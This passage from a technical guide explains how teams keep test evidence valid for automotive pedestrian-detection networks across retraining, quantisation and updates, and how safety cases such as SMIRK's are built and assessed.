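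Qualifying even a conventional tool with the qualification tables requires an ASIL, but ISO 21448 doesn't assign one. In the Qualcomm example, the motorway feature that activated on the wrong road had no ASIL, although its hazard needed SOTIF work. Under a literal reading of the tables, the tools that test it would need no qualification. A team can instead choose the level by how severe the harm from a false pass could be, and agree on it with the assessor before the campaign.

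## Keeping evidence valid when data, model or hardware changes

A test result applies only to the network, images and settings that produced it. During a vehicle project, engineers retrain the network, correct labels, compress the network to fit the car's computer and later send updates to cars on the road. After each change, the team must decide which earlier results are still valid. This requires traceability, meaning recorded links between requirements, data, model versions, tests, failures and corrections.

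### One failure from hazard to retest

The invented record below follows one missed pedestrian through the low-sun tests of the hypothetical brake. A generator takes a recording of a pedestrian and adds glare from a sun at a random height. As in the fog test, the network may miss at most 56 of 1,000 pedestrians.

| Link | Entry | What an assessor can't check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle hazard | H-03: the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian in its path | How much harm a miss could cause |
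| Network requirement | NR-12: miss less than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, with 95% confidence | Where the limit of 56 comes from |
| ODD condition | Sun 5 to 15 degrees above the horizon, behind the pedestrian | Whether the car has to cope with this glare |
| Data slice and version | Low sun, version 3: 1,000 pedestrians, none of them in the training data | Whether someone removed difficult images |
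| Model version | 2.3, with checksum; training data version 8 | Which network failed |
| Generated test | No. 417: sun at 8 degrees, seed 20417, generator version 1.4 | Whether the failure recurs |
| Result | Pedestrian missed; 94 misses in the slice, so the network fails | Whether the team applied the limit correctly |
| Failure cluster | C-9: pale coats against low sun, 61 of the 94 misses | Why the team chose this correction |
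| Correction | Change request 58: 2,400 new training images of pale coats, giving model 2.4 | What changed, and who approved it |
| Retest | Model 2.4 on slice version 4, with 1,000 new pedestrians: 41 misses, pass | Whether the correction works on people the developers hadn't seen |

Research tools usually save the test settings and the result, but seldom record a hazard, a requirement or an ODD condition. Most papers stop after reporting failures, so their tools have no place to record a correction or a retest. The tools may identify a version only by its file name, which stays the same when someone overwrites the file. A checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, would reveal the change.

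A test result that doesn't record the slice version can hide a serious error. Suppose someone deletes 50 of the 94 missed images as "unrealistic" and reruns the test. The unchanged network now misses 44 of 950 pedestrians and passes. An assessor who sees only "low sun: 44 misses" can't tell whether the network was corrected or the images were deleted.

### What Automotive SPICE requires

Carmakers commonly evaluate suppliers with Automotive SPICE, a model for rating how well a company carries out its development processes. VDA QMC, the quality management centre of the German automotive industry association, publishes the model. Version 4.0 added machine learning processes in 2023. VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2026), a preview of version 4.1, contains four engineering processes for machine learning (MLE) and one supporting process for data (SUP.11).

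| Process | What the company must do | Example from the low-sun record |
|---|---|---|
| MLE.1, requirements | Specify what the network must do, and the characteristics and expected distribution of its data | The 7% limit; the shares of sun heights and clothing |
| MLE.2, architecture | Document the network, the processing around it and the starting values for training | The image processing before the detector |
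| MLE.3, training | Select training data by a defined approach and optimise the network | Training data version 8 |
| MLE.4, testing | Test both the trained network and the version for the car, on data kept out of training | Slice versions 3 and 4 |
| SUP.11, data management | Collect, label and check data, and monitor its sources for changes | The labels of the 1,000 pedestrians |

For MLE.4, the company needs an expected result for every test image, pass and fail criteria, and a planned frequency for each scenario. A search for failures has no planned frequencies, so its output can't serve as the MLE.4 test set, but it can supply one of the additional data sets that Automotive SPICE allows for purposes such as robustness.

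Other processes cover the problem reports and change requests at the end of the record. Each problem needs a unique identifier, a cause and enough information to reproduce it. Each change request needs links to the problem report and to everything the change affects, and it needs approval before anyone implements it. VDA QMC also notes that links alone don't make the linked items consistent. For example, the links from requirement NR-12 could lead to a slice in which the sun stands at 30 degrees, and a program that counts links would not detect the mismatch.

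In July, VDA QMC published its *Automotive SPICE Guidelines* (2026), which assessors use to rate companies against version 4.1. In a draft from March, VDA QMC (2026) accepted exploratory software tests that were not linked to a requirement, as long as each test was linked to its result. That would suit many research methods, but the draft had no equivalent rule for MLE.4, so a team should ask its assessor before relying on this exception.

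A good rating concerns the process. A supplier can earn one and still deliver a network that misses too many pedestrians.

### Dividing the evidence between carmaker and supplier

Part of the record usually belongs to another company. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, interviewed 19 people at three carmakers, a supplier and a labelling company about why data is hard to specify. The interviewees lacked common measures of how varied a dataset is, and often couldn't see how others had selected the data. Labels were inconsistent, and labelling guidelines were missing. Conventional purchasing also made data harder to specify, and Heyn and colleagues concluded that companies need new kinds of contract with more transparency and shared responsibility.

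Participants in a workshop held to check the findings cast 46 votes for the most important data problems, and none went to keeping data maintainable. The interviews and workshop ended in April 2022, before Automotive SPICE covered machine learning, so priorities may have changed since.

ISO 26262 already requires a development interface agreement, in which customer and supplier list the safety work each will do and the documents they will exchange. The two companies could extend theirs for the pedestrian brake as follows.

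| Material | Who keeps it | What the other company receives |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards, ODD and vehicle requirements | Carmaker | Limits and slice definitions |
| Training data and labels | Supplier | Version list, labelling rules and a right to inspect samples |
| Weights | Supplier | A network that runs but can't be read, with a checksum for each delivery |
| Results of the supplier's tests | Supplier | The result for every image, as well as totals |
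| Data for final verification | Carmaker | Totals for each slice |
| Recordings from customers' cars | Carmaker | Failures that the carmaker releases for training |

The carmaker needs the result for every image so that it can compare old and new networks image by image. The contract should require the supplier to announce any change to the weights, the labelling rules or the conversion software. For example, if the supplier stops labelling people who are more than half hidden, the miss rate falls even though the network is the same. Both companies need to keep the records for as long as the cars are in use, even after the contract ends.

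### What to test again after retraining

VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2023) defines regression verification as selectively verifying elements again to check that a change had no unintended effects. In ordinary software, engineers can often work out which elements to select. For example, changing a rule that rejects detections of pedestrians in mid-air can't alter the radar code. But retraining a network on images of people in pale coats can change nearly every weight, and therefore its response to any image. If model 2.3 passed a test on dark coats in fog, engineers have reason to expect that the retrained model 2.4 will pass too, but they can't be sure without running the test again.

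| Approach | What the team runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full retest | Every test, on the new version | Time, especially in a closed loop |
| Selection by slice | Slices that the change probably affects | Side effects in other slices |
| Differential testing | Both versions on the same inputs, looking for differences | Failures that both versions share |

The choice depends on how long the tests take. Running a detector on 12,000 stored images takes little time, so there is no good reason to run only some of them. But the earlier campaign of 5,000 closed-loop scenarios occupies 20 simulators for more than five days. The team could instead run the 1,000 scenarios that involve low sun or pale clothing, plus 300 drawn at random from the other 4,000, which takes less than a day and a half. If none of the 300 changes from a pass to a failure, the team can claim with 95% confidence that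 fewer than 1% of the 4,000 have changed this way, which could still be almost 40 scenarios.

Running both versions on the same images also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose model 2.3 missed 30 of 1,000 pedestrians under an overcast sky and model 2.4 misses 42. Both meet the requirement, and if the two results came from different images, the increase could easily be chance. On the same images, the team can see that model 2.4 newly misses 20 people and newly finds 8. If the models were equally good, the chance of 20 or more of the 28 changes being new misses would be only 1.8%. Across 12 slices, the chance of at least one such false alarm is about 20%, so the team should confirm the finding on new images. The team now knows that model 2.4 has lost part of its safety margin and can look at the 20 newly missed people before deciding.

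### CoCoMagic: searching for differences

Comparing versions on stored tests can only reveal changes that those tests cover. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) proposed CoCoMagic, which searches for new scenarios where two versions behave differently.

CoCoMagic evolves two populations side by side. One contains driving scenarios, and the other contains changes to them, such as adding a pedestrian or turning sunshine into rain. For each combination, it simulates both versions with and without the change and checks a metamorphic relation, for example that the car should slow down when a pedestrian appears ahead. If $E$ measures how badly a version breaks the relation, with negative values meaning that it doesn't, the score is

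$$\left|\max(E_{\text{new}},0)-\max(E_{\text{old}},0)\right|.$$

The search keeps the scenarios and changes that produce the highest scores in combination.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues used a search method called CoCoMagic to compare the published version of InterFuser with one they had retrained on additional simulated data. They ran each search method ten times, with up to 500 CARLA simulations per run. CoCoMagic's average score was 1.55, against 1.01 for a standard genetic algorithm and 1.11 for random search. It was also faster, taking 7.4 hours per run compared with about 9 for the others, which wasted time on impossible scenes such as overlapping objects. In one scenario it found, a pedestrian stands on a crossing in the rain. The original InterFuser stopped at a safe distance, but the retrained one kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian.

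If both versions drive past the pedestrian equally badly, the score is 0, so CoCoMagic can't replace tests against the requirement. Because the score uses the absolute difference, the search also favors scenarios in which the new version is better. A team that only wants to find scenarios in which the new version is worse can leave out the absolute value.

CoCoMagic can also keep the search close to about 800 recorded situations by starting from them and penalising distance from them. This brought the scenarios 47% closer to the recordings, but the search found 34% fewer distinct differences, and their average score was 35% lower. The recordings came from earlier drives in CARLA, so "realistic" here means similar to ordinary simulated traffic. A carmaker would have to use situations recorded by its own fleet.

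Finally, CoCoMagic summarises the differences as rules that describe when the versions behave differently, such as in a certain combination of speed and weather. Four industry experts rated ten of these rules 4.0 out of 5 for clarity and 3.8 for helping them decide what to test. The rules could therefore help a team choose slices for retesting, but the evidence covers only one driving system and one retraining.

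### The network in the laboratory and the network in the car

Engineers change a network before it goes into a car, even if they don't retrain it. They convert it from the training framework's format to one that the car's chip can run, and the chip's software may calculate some functions differently. They usually also make the network smaller and faster, in ways that can affect some slices of the data more than others.

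Quantisation replaces a network's precise numbers with whole numbers, often from −128 to 127, multiplied by a fixed step. With a step of 0.05, 0.92 becomes 18 steps, or 0.90, and the largest possible value is 6.35. Engineers often choose the step by running sample images through the network. If none of these images contains glare, a value of 9 that occurs only in glare will be cut to 6.35.

**Pruning** removes weights that contribute little. Weights that matter only for detecting wheelchair users contribute little on average, so removing them may hardly change average accuracy.

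Practitioners in the nine-company study by Song and colleagues also mentioned distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate the larger one. They repeat simulation tests after such steps. Distillation produces a new network, so a team should treat it like retraining. Automotive SPICE has required tests of the deployed network since version 4.0, as Eclipse S-CORE's *MLE.4 Machine Learning Model Testing* shows, but the standard sets no tolerance for differences.

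A team can compare the two networks in five steps.

1. Store checksums of both networks, the version of the conversion software and the sample images used for quantisation.
2. Set the tolerances before looking at any outputs. In this example, confidence scores may differ by 0.05, and the boxes from the two networks must overlap by at least 90%.
3. Feed both networks identical, fully prepared images, then repeat the comparison from raw camera data. If the outputs differ only with raw data, the cause lies in the image processing.
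4. Count the pedestrians whom only one network detects, separately for each slice.
5. Apply the original pass criterion to the deployed network.

Suppose the brake accepts a detection when its score is at least 0.50.

| Pedestrian | Score in the laboratory | Score on the car's chip | Difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, overcast, 20 m | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 | None |
| Dark coat, overcast, 45 m | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.08 | Outside the tolerance, but still detected |
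| Pale coat, low sun, 35 m | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.03 | Within the tolerance, but now missed |
| Partly hidden adult, 30 m | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.04 | Within the tolerance, and now detected |

The tolerance on scores helps engineers find faults in the conversion, such as whatever lowered the score of the dark coat. It can't show that the network is still safe, because a difference of 0.03 is enough to miss the pedestrian in the pale coat. On all 1,000 low-sun pedestrians from the retest, the deployed network misses 19 that the original found and finds 3 that the original missed. Misses rise from 41 to 57, one more than the limit, so the network that passed in the laboratory fails on the car's chip. The engineers could add glare to the sample images and quantise the network again, but they would then need new pedestrians for the next verification.

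Hardware-in-the-loop tests follow once the outputs agree. The team feeds sensor data through the real connections into the final control unit and first checks that the detections match those from the previous comparison. It then measures timing, which a comparison of stored images leaves out. Suppose the brake needs three detections in a row, and the chip processes an image in 0.05 seconds when cool but in 0.09 seconds when heat slows it. Recognition then takes 0.27 seconds instead of 0.15, which exceeds the 0.2 seconds assumed in the earlier crossing example. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 1.7 metres in the extra 0.12 seconds. Because the rig runs in real time, the team should reserve it for scenarios in which the car only just stops, those in which the two networks disagreed, and a random sample of the rest.

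### Updates over the air

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates, including those sent to cars over a mobile connection. It requires manufacturers to have a certified management system for updates. Before each release, the manufacturer must identify the systems that the update affects, check that the update is compatible with the cars that will receive it, and assess whether it affects anything covered by type approval. If the change requires a new or extended approval, the manufacturer must obtain it before release. If an installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. ISO 24089 describes the engineering work behind updates, and *February 2026* (iTeh Standards, 2026) reports a further standard on carrying out updates securely.

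The regulation doesn't prescribe how to retest a neural network, so the manufacturer has to justify the tests it chooses. For the pedestrian brake, it would also have to clarify with the technical service whether the track tests under Regulation No. 152 need repeating.

Cars of the same model may contain different hardware. Three camera versions and two control units make six combinations, and a network that passes on one may miss more pedestrians on another. The trace record should therefore include the hardware combination. The team must also keep the evidence for old versions, because some owners postpone updates and some cars return to an earlier version.

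One company releases software in phases with mileage targets, a practitioner there told Song and colleagues. Phased release can confirm earlier results quickly. A thousand cars that each drive 40 km a day cover 240,000 km in six days, the distance the earlier example required to show that ghost braking is rare enough. But customers bear the risk during those six days, so the evidence for release has to exist beforehand.

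### Using field failures without spoiling the final test

Recordings from customers' cars show failures that nobody thought to test for. Developers will want to train on these recordings and will be tempted to add them to the final test as well. VDA QMC's draft guidelines warn that information about a test set leaks into the network whenever developers optimise against that set. If developers make major changes to the network based on the test set, the assessor may rate the test approach no higher than "partially achieved", the second-lowest of four grades.

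Leakage can happen when a team uses the test images to choose a network, even if it never trains on them. Suppose a team tests ten networks and releases one that passes. Each misses exactly 7% of pedestrians, so each has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the ten results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be about 40%. Because the networks are tested on the same images, their results are correlated, which makes the chance lower than 40%, but it is still above 5%.

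Separate data sets prevent this.

| Data set | What goes in | Who may see the images |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Field failures and other training data | All developers |
| Regression | Field failures kept out of training, and older tests | Developers, after each run |
| Final verification | New random encounters from each slice | A separate verification team |

A field failure should go into the development or regression set, never directly into final verification. The verification team can still use it to define a slice, as it can with failures found by a search. For example, if customers' cars miss people carrying umbrellas, the team collects a new random sample of encounters with such people and keeps it from the developers. If the network fails on these encounters, the team tells the developers the total for the slice and moves any image they need to see into the development set.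 It then tests the next version on new encounters.

The team should put all frames from an event in the same data set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. It should also keep recordings of the same person or crossing together. If 30 recordings from one school crossing go into training and 10 into final verification, the network may do well on those 10 because it has learned the background.

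Field data also has gaps. If cars upload a recording only when the driver brakes hard, the carmaker will never see a case where the network missed a pedestrian, the driver didn't notice either, and the pedestrian jumped aside. The nine-company study reports that restrictions on moving data across borders can also force a company to store recordings locally and remove personal details. If the company blurs faces, the team should check that the network responds to the blurred pedestrian as it did to the original, because the recording may no longer reproduce the failure.

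## Building the safety case and having it assessed

A safety case is a structured argument that a car is safe, and an assessor judges whether the argument holds. Because a count of missed pedestrians isn't enough to show that the car is safe, the team also has to explain why the limit on misses is right, why the test images represent the road, and why the results apply to the network in the car.

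Borg and colleagues believed theirs was the first complete and fully public safety case for a machine learning component in driver assistance. It covers SMIRK's pedestrian recognition, which consists of the detector and a "safety cage". The cage contains the second network, which rejects images unlike the training data, and the hand-written plausibility rules.

### AMLAS and its 34 artefacts

The team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides reusable argument patterns and a process for producing the evidence. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the method applies to offline supervised learning, in which developers train a network on labelled examples before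 deploying it. A network that keeps learning in the car needs a different safety argument.

| Stage | What the team has to show | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which vehicle safety requirements depend on the component | Brake for pedestrians, and only for them |
| 2. Requirements | The component's requirements follow from those of the vehicle | Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
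| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres |
| 4. Learning | The type of network and its training are suitable | YOLOv5s, a standard detector with about 7.5 million parameters |
| 5. Verification | The network meets its requirements on data that never influenced training | 208,884 images |
| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold inside the complete system | 38 simulated braking scenarios |

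The stages involve 34 artefacts. Twelve make up the argument, with one pattern and one completed argument per stage. The other 22 are descriptions, requirements, data sets, the network, logs and test results.

The patterns are diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which connects each claim to the sub-claims and evidence that support it. In the verification stage, the main claim is that the network meets its safety requirements. A good test result supports only part of this claim, so the team must also argue that the test data are sufficient, that the test platform represents the one in the car, and that the testers worked independently of the developers. If any of these sub-claims is false, the test result may be worthless, even if the network missed very few pedestrians.

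GSN doesn't help much with judging whether evidence is good enough. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that teams sometimes draw the diagrams to document decisions they have already made. It also criticises AMLAS for relying on manual work and concentrating on development rather than what happens after release.

### From the ODD to separate test data

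Borg and colleagues kept the ODD narrow so that they could complete the whole safety case, but it was still large. They adapted most of the requirements from earlier research on pedestrian detection. Reviewers from the partner organisations then inspected the requirements and the data specification, first individually and then in a joint meeting. The inspection of the requirements led to two more, that the component must identify pedestrians regardless of their size and regardless of their appearance.

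A traceability matrix links the component's 12 requirements to 19 data requirements. The 7% limit on missed pedestrians, for example, links only to the requirement that the images show every type of pedestrian in the ODD. The matrix omits a twentieth data requirement, which calls for both positive and negative examples.

Besides the 4,928 pedestrian scenarios, the team simulated 100 in which a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crosses the road. These shapes stand for objects that the car must not brake for. The team divided the human figures and shapes among three data sets.

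| Data set | Human figures | Shapes | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder | Training and setting thresholds |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone | Developers' own tests |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid | Independent final test |

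Engineers from the company Infotiv led the verification and took no part in developing the network, which another company, Semcon, led.

Two thresholds determine what counts as a detection. A predicted box is correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. The team chose this value after discussing example images. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and SMIRK ignores boxes that score below 0.448. At this threshold, the detector produced one false detection per 1,000 images on the validation part of the development data, the limit set in the requirements.

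The confidence threshold didn't work as well on new objects. Within 80 metres, the detector produced 4.2 false detections per 1,000 images in the internal test, mostly on cones and spheres. It therefore met the limit only with the safety cage.

### What SMIRK's results show

Borg and colleagues concluded that the component met all its requirements on the verification data.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
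|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with at least two misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test report | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row contradicts this conclusion. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the team compared the result with a limit of 3%. Under the original 1% limit, the detector passes on its own but fails with the safety cage.

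The cage reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but increased misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. That could still be acceptable, because the team thought drivers could avoid hitting a pedestrian the system missed but could not prevent braking triggered by a false detection. However, the additional misses were very unevenly distributed.

The team reported results for the whole verification set and for eight data slices: near, far, running, walking and partly visible pedestrians, and men, women and children. The construction worker was the only man in the verification data. He accounts for 2,546 of the cage's 2,762 additional misses, all of which occurred within 50 metres. Each figure went through the same scenarios, so about a third of the nearby images show him. The component missed him in about 8.5% of those images. Within 50 metres, it missed the child in only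 0.81% of images, although the team called children the most troublesome slice.

This is probably because the cage's network had learned from only three figures and treated the construction worker as an anomaly. The 7% limit applies to all pedestrians together, so a rate of 8.5% for one figure doesn't breach it, but that rate is hard to reconcile with the requirement to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. The component also missed 22% of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture. Borg and colleagues recorded this second problem in a log of erroneous behaviour, one of the AMLAS artefacts.

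For the system tests, the team varied starting position, distance, appearance, walking speed and direction, and the car's speed. This gave 2,430 combinations for pedestrians and 324 for shapes. The team reduced these to 38 tests by aiming for pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. It then repeated the tests with random changes of up to 10%.

SMIRK started braking at the first possible image in all 25 pedestrian tests and never braked for a shape. The car still hit the pedestrian in two tests, which count as passes because the criterion was only that the car starts braking. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the impact. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s. If the brakes had acted after 0.3 seconds and slowed the car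 at 8 m/s², it would have hit her at about 8.5 m/s. An assessor would want to know why the car hardly slowed.

### Lessons and limits of the SMIRK case

Borg and colleagues found that SOTIF and AMLAS work well together, even when a team starts using them after building a first prototype. SOTIF deals with the whole system, while AMLAS specifies the evidence for the machine learning part.

They spent a lot of time agreeing on what their measurements meant. For example, if the network finds a pedestrian but draws the box much too large, its overlap with the correct box falls below 0.5 and the result counts as a false detection, although braking would be correct. They recommend internal training on such terms. They also found that choosing the best of several trained networks involves a safety decision, because the measure used for the choice determines which errors count most. They used a simple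 measure because it was easier to explain.

The team also learned to give the safety cage only the part of the image around the detected object, stretched to a standard shape. When the team used the whole image, the network recognised large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone changed too few pixels to stand out.

The industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability. To keep the project going, the researchers largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what. This was acceptable for a demonstrator, but an assessor of a real product needs to know who made and approved each decision.

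The safety case does not show whether SMIRK would be safe on a real road. The same simulator produced the training images, the test images and the system tests, and nobody compared the simulator with a real car. Apart from moving clouds, the scenes hardly varied, so the network never had to distinguish a pedestrian from a tree trunk or a road sign. The car stood still during all the recordings for the three data sets. All pedestrians had the same simulated radar signature, and all shapes shared a simpler one.

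Borg and colleagues acknowledge the limited variety and the simplified radar, and warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They expect its requirements to carry over to a real system, but expect the most change in the data and deployment stages, which would need recordings from real cameras and tests with a real car.

### A battery estimator assessed under ISO/PAS 8800

Skoglund and colleagues explored how an independent assessor could judge an AI component under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. Their example is a network that estimates an electric car's battery charge from voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

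| | SMIRK | Battery estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | ISO 21448 and AMLAS | ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Input | Camera images, after a radar alarm | Voltage, current and temperature |
| Safety cage | A second network and hand-written rules | A simple monitor without AI |
| Robustness tests | Unfamiliar people and objects | Faulty sensor values |
| Outcome | A complete safety case for one component | An assessment approach and first experiments |

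The most useful difference is in the safety cage. The proposed battery monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous estimate. It is simple enough to develop to a high ASIL with conventional methods, and it gives assessors a clear boundary between the two standards. SMIRK's cage contains a network that also needs evidence about training data and unfamiliar inputs. Skoglund and colleagues caution that unless a monitor catches every dangerous failure of the AI component, some of the safety requirements will still apply to that component.

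They also list what an assessor should learn from each test. For example, fault injection can show whether comparing redundant inputs detects a sensor stuck at a plausible value.

The experiments held one bit of an input number at 0 or 1 and compared the network's estimates with those from undamaged data. Testing both values at 62 bit positions in each of three inputs gave 372 faults. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors in the estimated charge. Holding a bit at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but those temperature faults had the smallest effect on the estimates, so the size of an input error doesn't predict the size of the output error.

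At least 25 of the 372 faults changed nothing because the bits were already 1. A team that counted these as passed tests would overstate the network's robustness.

An assessor could also object that the published error measures ignore direction, although an estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. Another possible objection is that the data came only from batteries being discharged, whereas overcharging happens during charging. Skoglund and colleagues thought the results would illustrate charging too, but they didn't test this. They also left evaluating the monitor for later, so the experiments show that a monitor is needed but not that the proposed one works.

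### How an assessment proceeds

These cases provide little evidence of how assessors question test results for neural networks. Borg and colleagues had their safety case reviewed in workshops and by a journal, but not in a formal assessment. Skoglund and colleagues wrote for assessors but didn't describe an assessment. The procedure below is therefore based on the standards and ordinary engineering practice, not on assessors' accounts.

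For a requirement rated ASIL C, such as the one behind the hypothetical fog test, ISO 26262 requires an assessor from another team with a different direct superior. ASIL D requires greater independence. SMIRK's image tests had independent testers, but three of the paper's authors decided together whether two of the requirements-based system tests had passed. One worked for Semcon, which had led the network's development, and the other two worked for the institute that had supported it. An assessor would probably ask someone else to confirm their verdicts.

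The team should expect to provide

- the description of the function, its ODD and the hazard analysis,
- the requirements, with the derivation of each limit,
- the data specification, labelling rules and versions,
- the test plan, with the date on which the team fixed the pass criteria,
- all results, including failed and repeated campaigns,
- the evidence for the simulator and other tools, and
- the list of open failures, changes and accepted risks.

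Nobody can check hundreds of thousands of images by hand, so the assessor examines a sample. The assessor should pick some items at random and others because they are high-risk, such as results that barely passed, limits that changed and images that someone removed. The team should not choose the items, because it would naturally pick its tidiest records.

For each item, the assessor follows the links from the hazard to the test result and back. In SMIRK's case, an assessor following the requirement on image sequences would find the change from 1% to 3%. An assessor following the one on missed pedestrians would find that one table gives 2,972 misses within 50 metres and another gives 2,927. The number of correct detections confirms the lower figure. The discrepancy doesn't affect the verdict, but it is a reason to check more of the tables.

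Under ISO 26262, the assessor recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. For the hypothetical brake, a condition might be to exclude low sun from the ODD until the team has run track tests in low sun.

### Four objections and how to answer them

A team can look for objections before the assessor does. In Assurance 2.0, which Chen and colleagues describe, the safety case includes counterarguments called defeaters. The team must refute each one or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. A defeater for SMIRK could be that the safety cage rejects construction workers. SMIRK's documents also illustrate four objections that any method imported from research is likely to face.

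**"The tests don't cover what you claim."** Borg and colleagues write that their 25 pedestrian tests achieve complete pairwise coverage. That is impossible with 25 tests, because six figures and five walking directions make 30 pairs, and each test covers only one. The published list leaves out nine pairs. For instance, the child never walks straight towards the car. The only person who does is the woman whom the car hit at almost full speed. The test plan also lists stationary objects, but none of the 13 tests with shapes includes a stationary one, such as a cone standing in the road.

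The team could adequately answer by running the missing tests or limiting the claim to the pairs the tests cover. It should also explain why pairs are enough, because a failure that requires a dark coat, low sun and a fast car together can escape even complete pairwise coverage. Claims about how often the network fails also require random encounters from each slice.

**"You have already used this test data."** SMIRK's team has a strong answer to this objection for its image tests, because the final verification used separate pedestrian figures and a separate company. The system tests are more open to the objection, because four of them use the man in business clothes, who also appears in the training images. The team could repeat these four tests with a new figure.

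An adequate answer generally includes a record of who had access to the final test data and a list of every run on it, including failed ones. If developers have used the results to improve or choose the network, the team needs new test data.

**"Where does this threshold come from?"** The team can explain SMIRK's confidence threshold of 0.448, since it recorded the data and the 93% limit from which it derived the value. The limit itself is harder to defend. The team took it from an example in AMLAS and checked that it worked in simulation, but didn't derive it from a tolerable number of injuries. For a real car, an adequate answer would start with the tolerable risk and show how the limit follows from it, given exposure, driver reactions and the other sensors.

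To justify the change from 1% to 3%, the team would have to produce an approved change request that is dated before the test and explains why two or three times as many bad sequences are still safe. Without one, it should report that the component failed.

Borg and colleagues published the code, the trained network, the test reports and about 185 GB of data, so anyone with access to the simulator can repeat their work. Few carmakers could publish as much, but a carmaker can still show an assessor that its tests are repeatable by letting the assessor watch someone else repeat them. A colleague who didn't build the test takes a sample of stored inputs, follows the written instructions on another computer and checks whether the results match the original ones within a tolerance set in advance.

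The paper that introduced the method describes the researchers' software, not the carmaker's adapted version, so citing it is not enough. If the original generator no longer runs, the team can still present the saved tests and their results, but it has to drop any claim that depends on the generator having searched thoroughly.

### What Mobileye's certificate attests

On 22 October 2026, the certification company TÜV SÜD issued a certificate to Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance systems, for the development of its automatic emergency brake. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026) reported that an independent audit had confirmed that the development process complies with ISO 21448. The audit covered the process and the measures for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, including those from the limits of sensors and perception.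 Almog Shany, Mobileye's chief safety officer, said the audit examined whether processes were reproducible, risk assessment was systematic and responsibilities were clear.

The summary of PR Newswire's *Mobileye获得TÜV南德首张AEB检验证书* (2026) also describes an audit of the development process, but the headlines could suggest a broader scope. Gasgoo's refers to "development and testing", and PR Newswire's calls the document an "AEB inspection certificate", which sounds as if TÜV SÜD had inspected the brake itself. Neither report gives a miss rate, a network version or a result for any data slice.

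ISO 26262 makes a similar distinction for functional safety. An audit examines whether a company carries out the required processes, while an assessment judges whether the product achieves functional safety. A good process makes it more likely that engineers will find a weakness in low sun, record it and fix it before release, but it doesn't determine how many pedestrians a particular network misses. Two networks from the same approved process could miss 3% and 9% of pedestrians in low sun. If the limit is 7%, the process should stop the second from reaching customers, but only test results can show which network exceeds the limit.

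Mobileye had received another approval of this kind in March of that year, when TÜV SÜD formally recommended its safety management system for level 4 driving. Mobileye described this as an independent assessment of its approach to safety governance. S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system* reported that the audit had confirmed conformity with Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, but the recommendation is not a type approval.

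A carmaker that buys the brake can use the October certificate as evidence that the supplier works systematically. To claim that the network is robust in low sun, the carmaker also needs test results for the delivered version with the car's camera and chip. Those tests need a justified limit and pedestrians that the developers had never used. The carmaker also has to check that the ODD in Mobileye's process matches the roads and conditions in the markets where it plans to sell the car.
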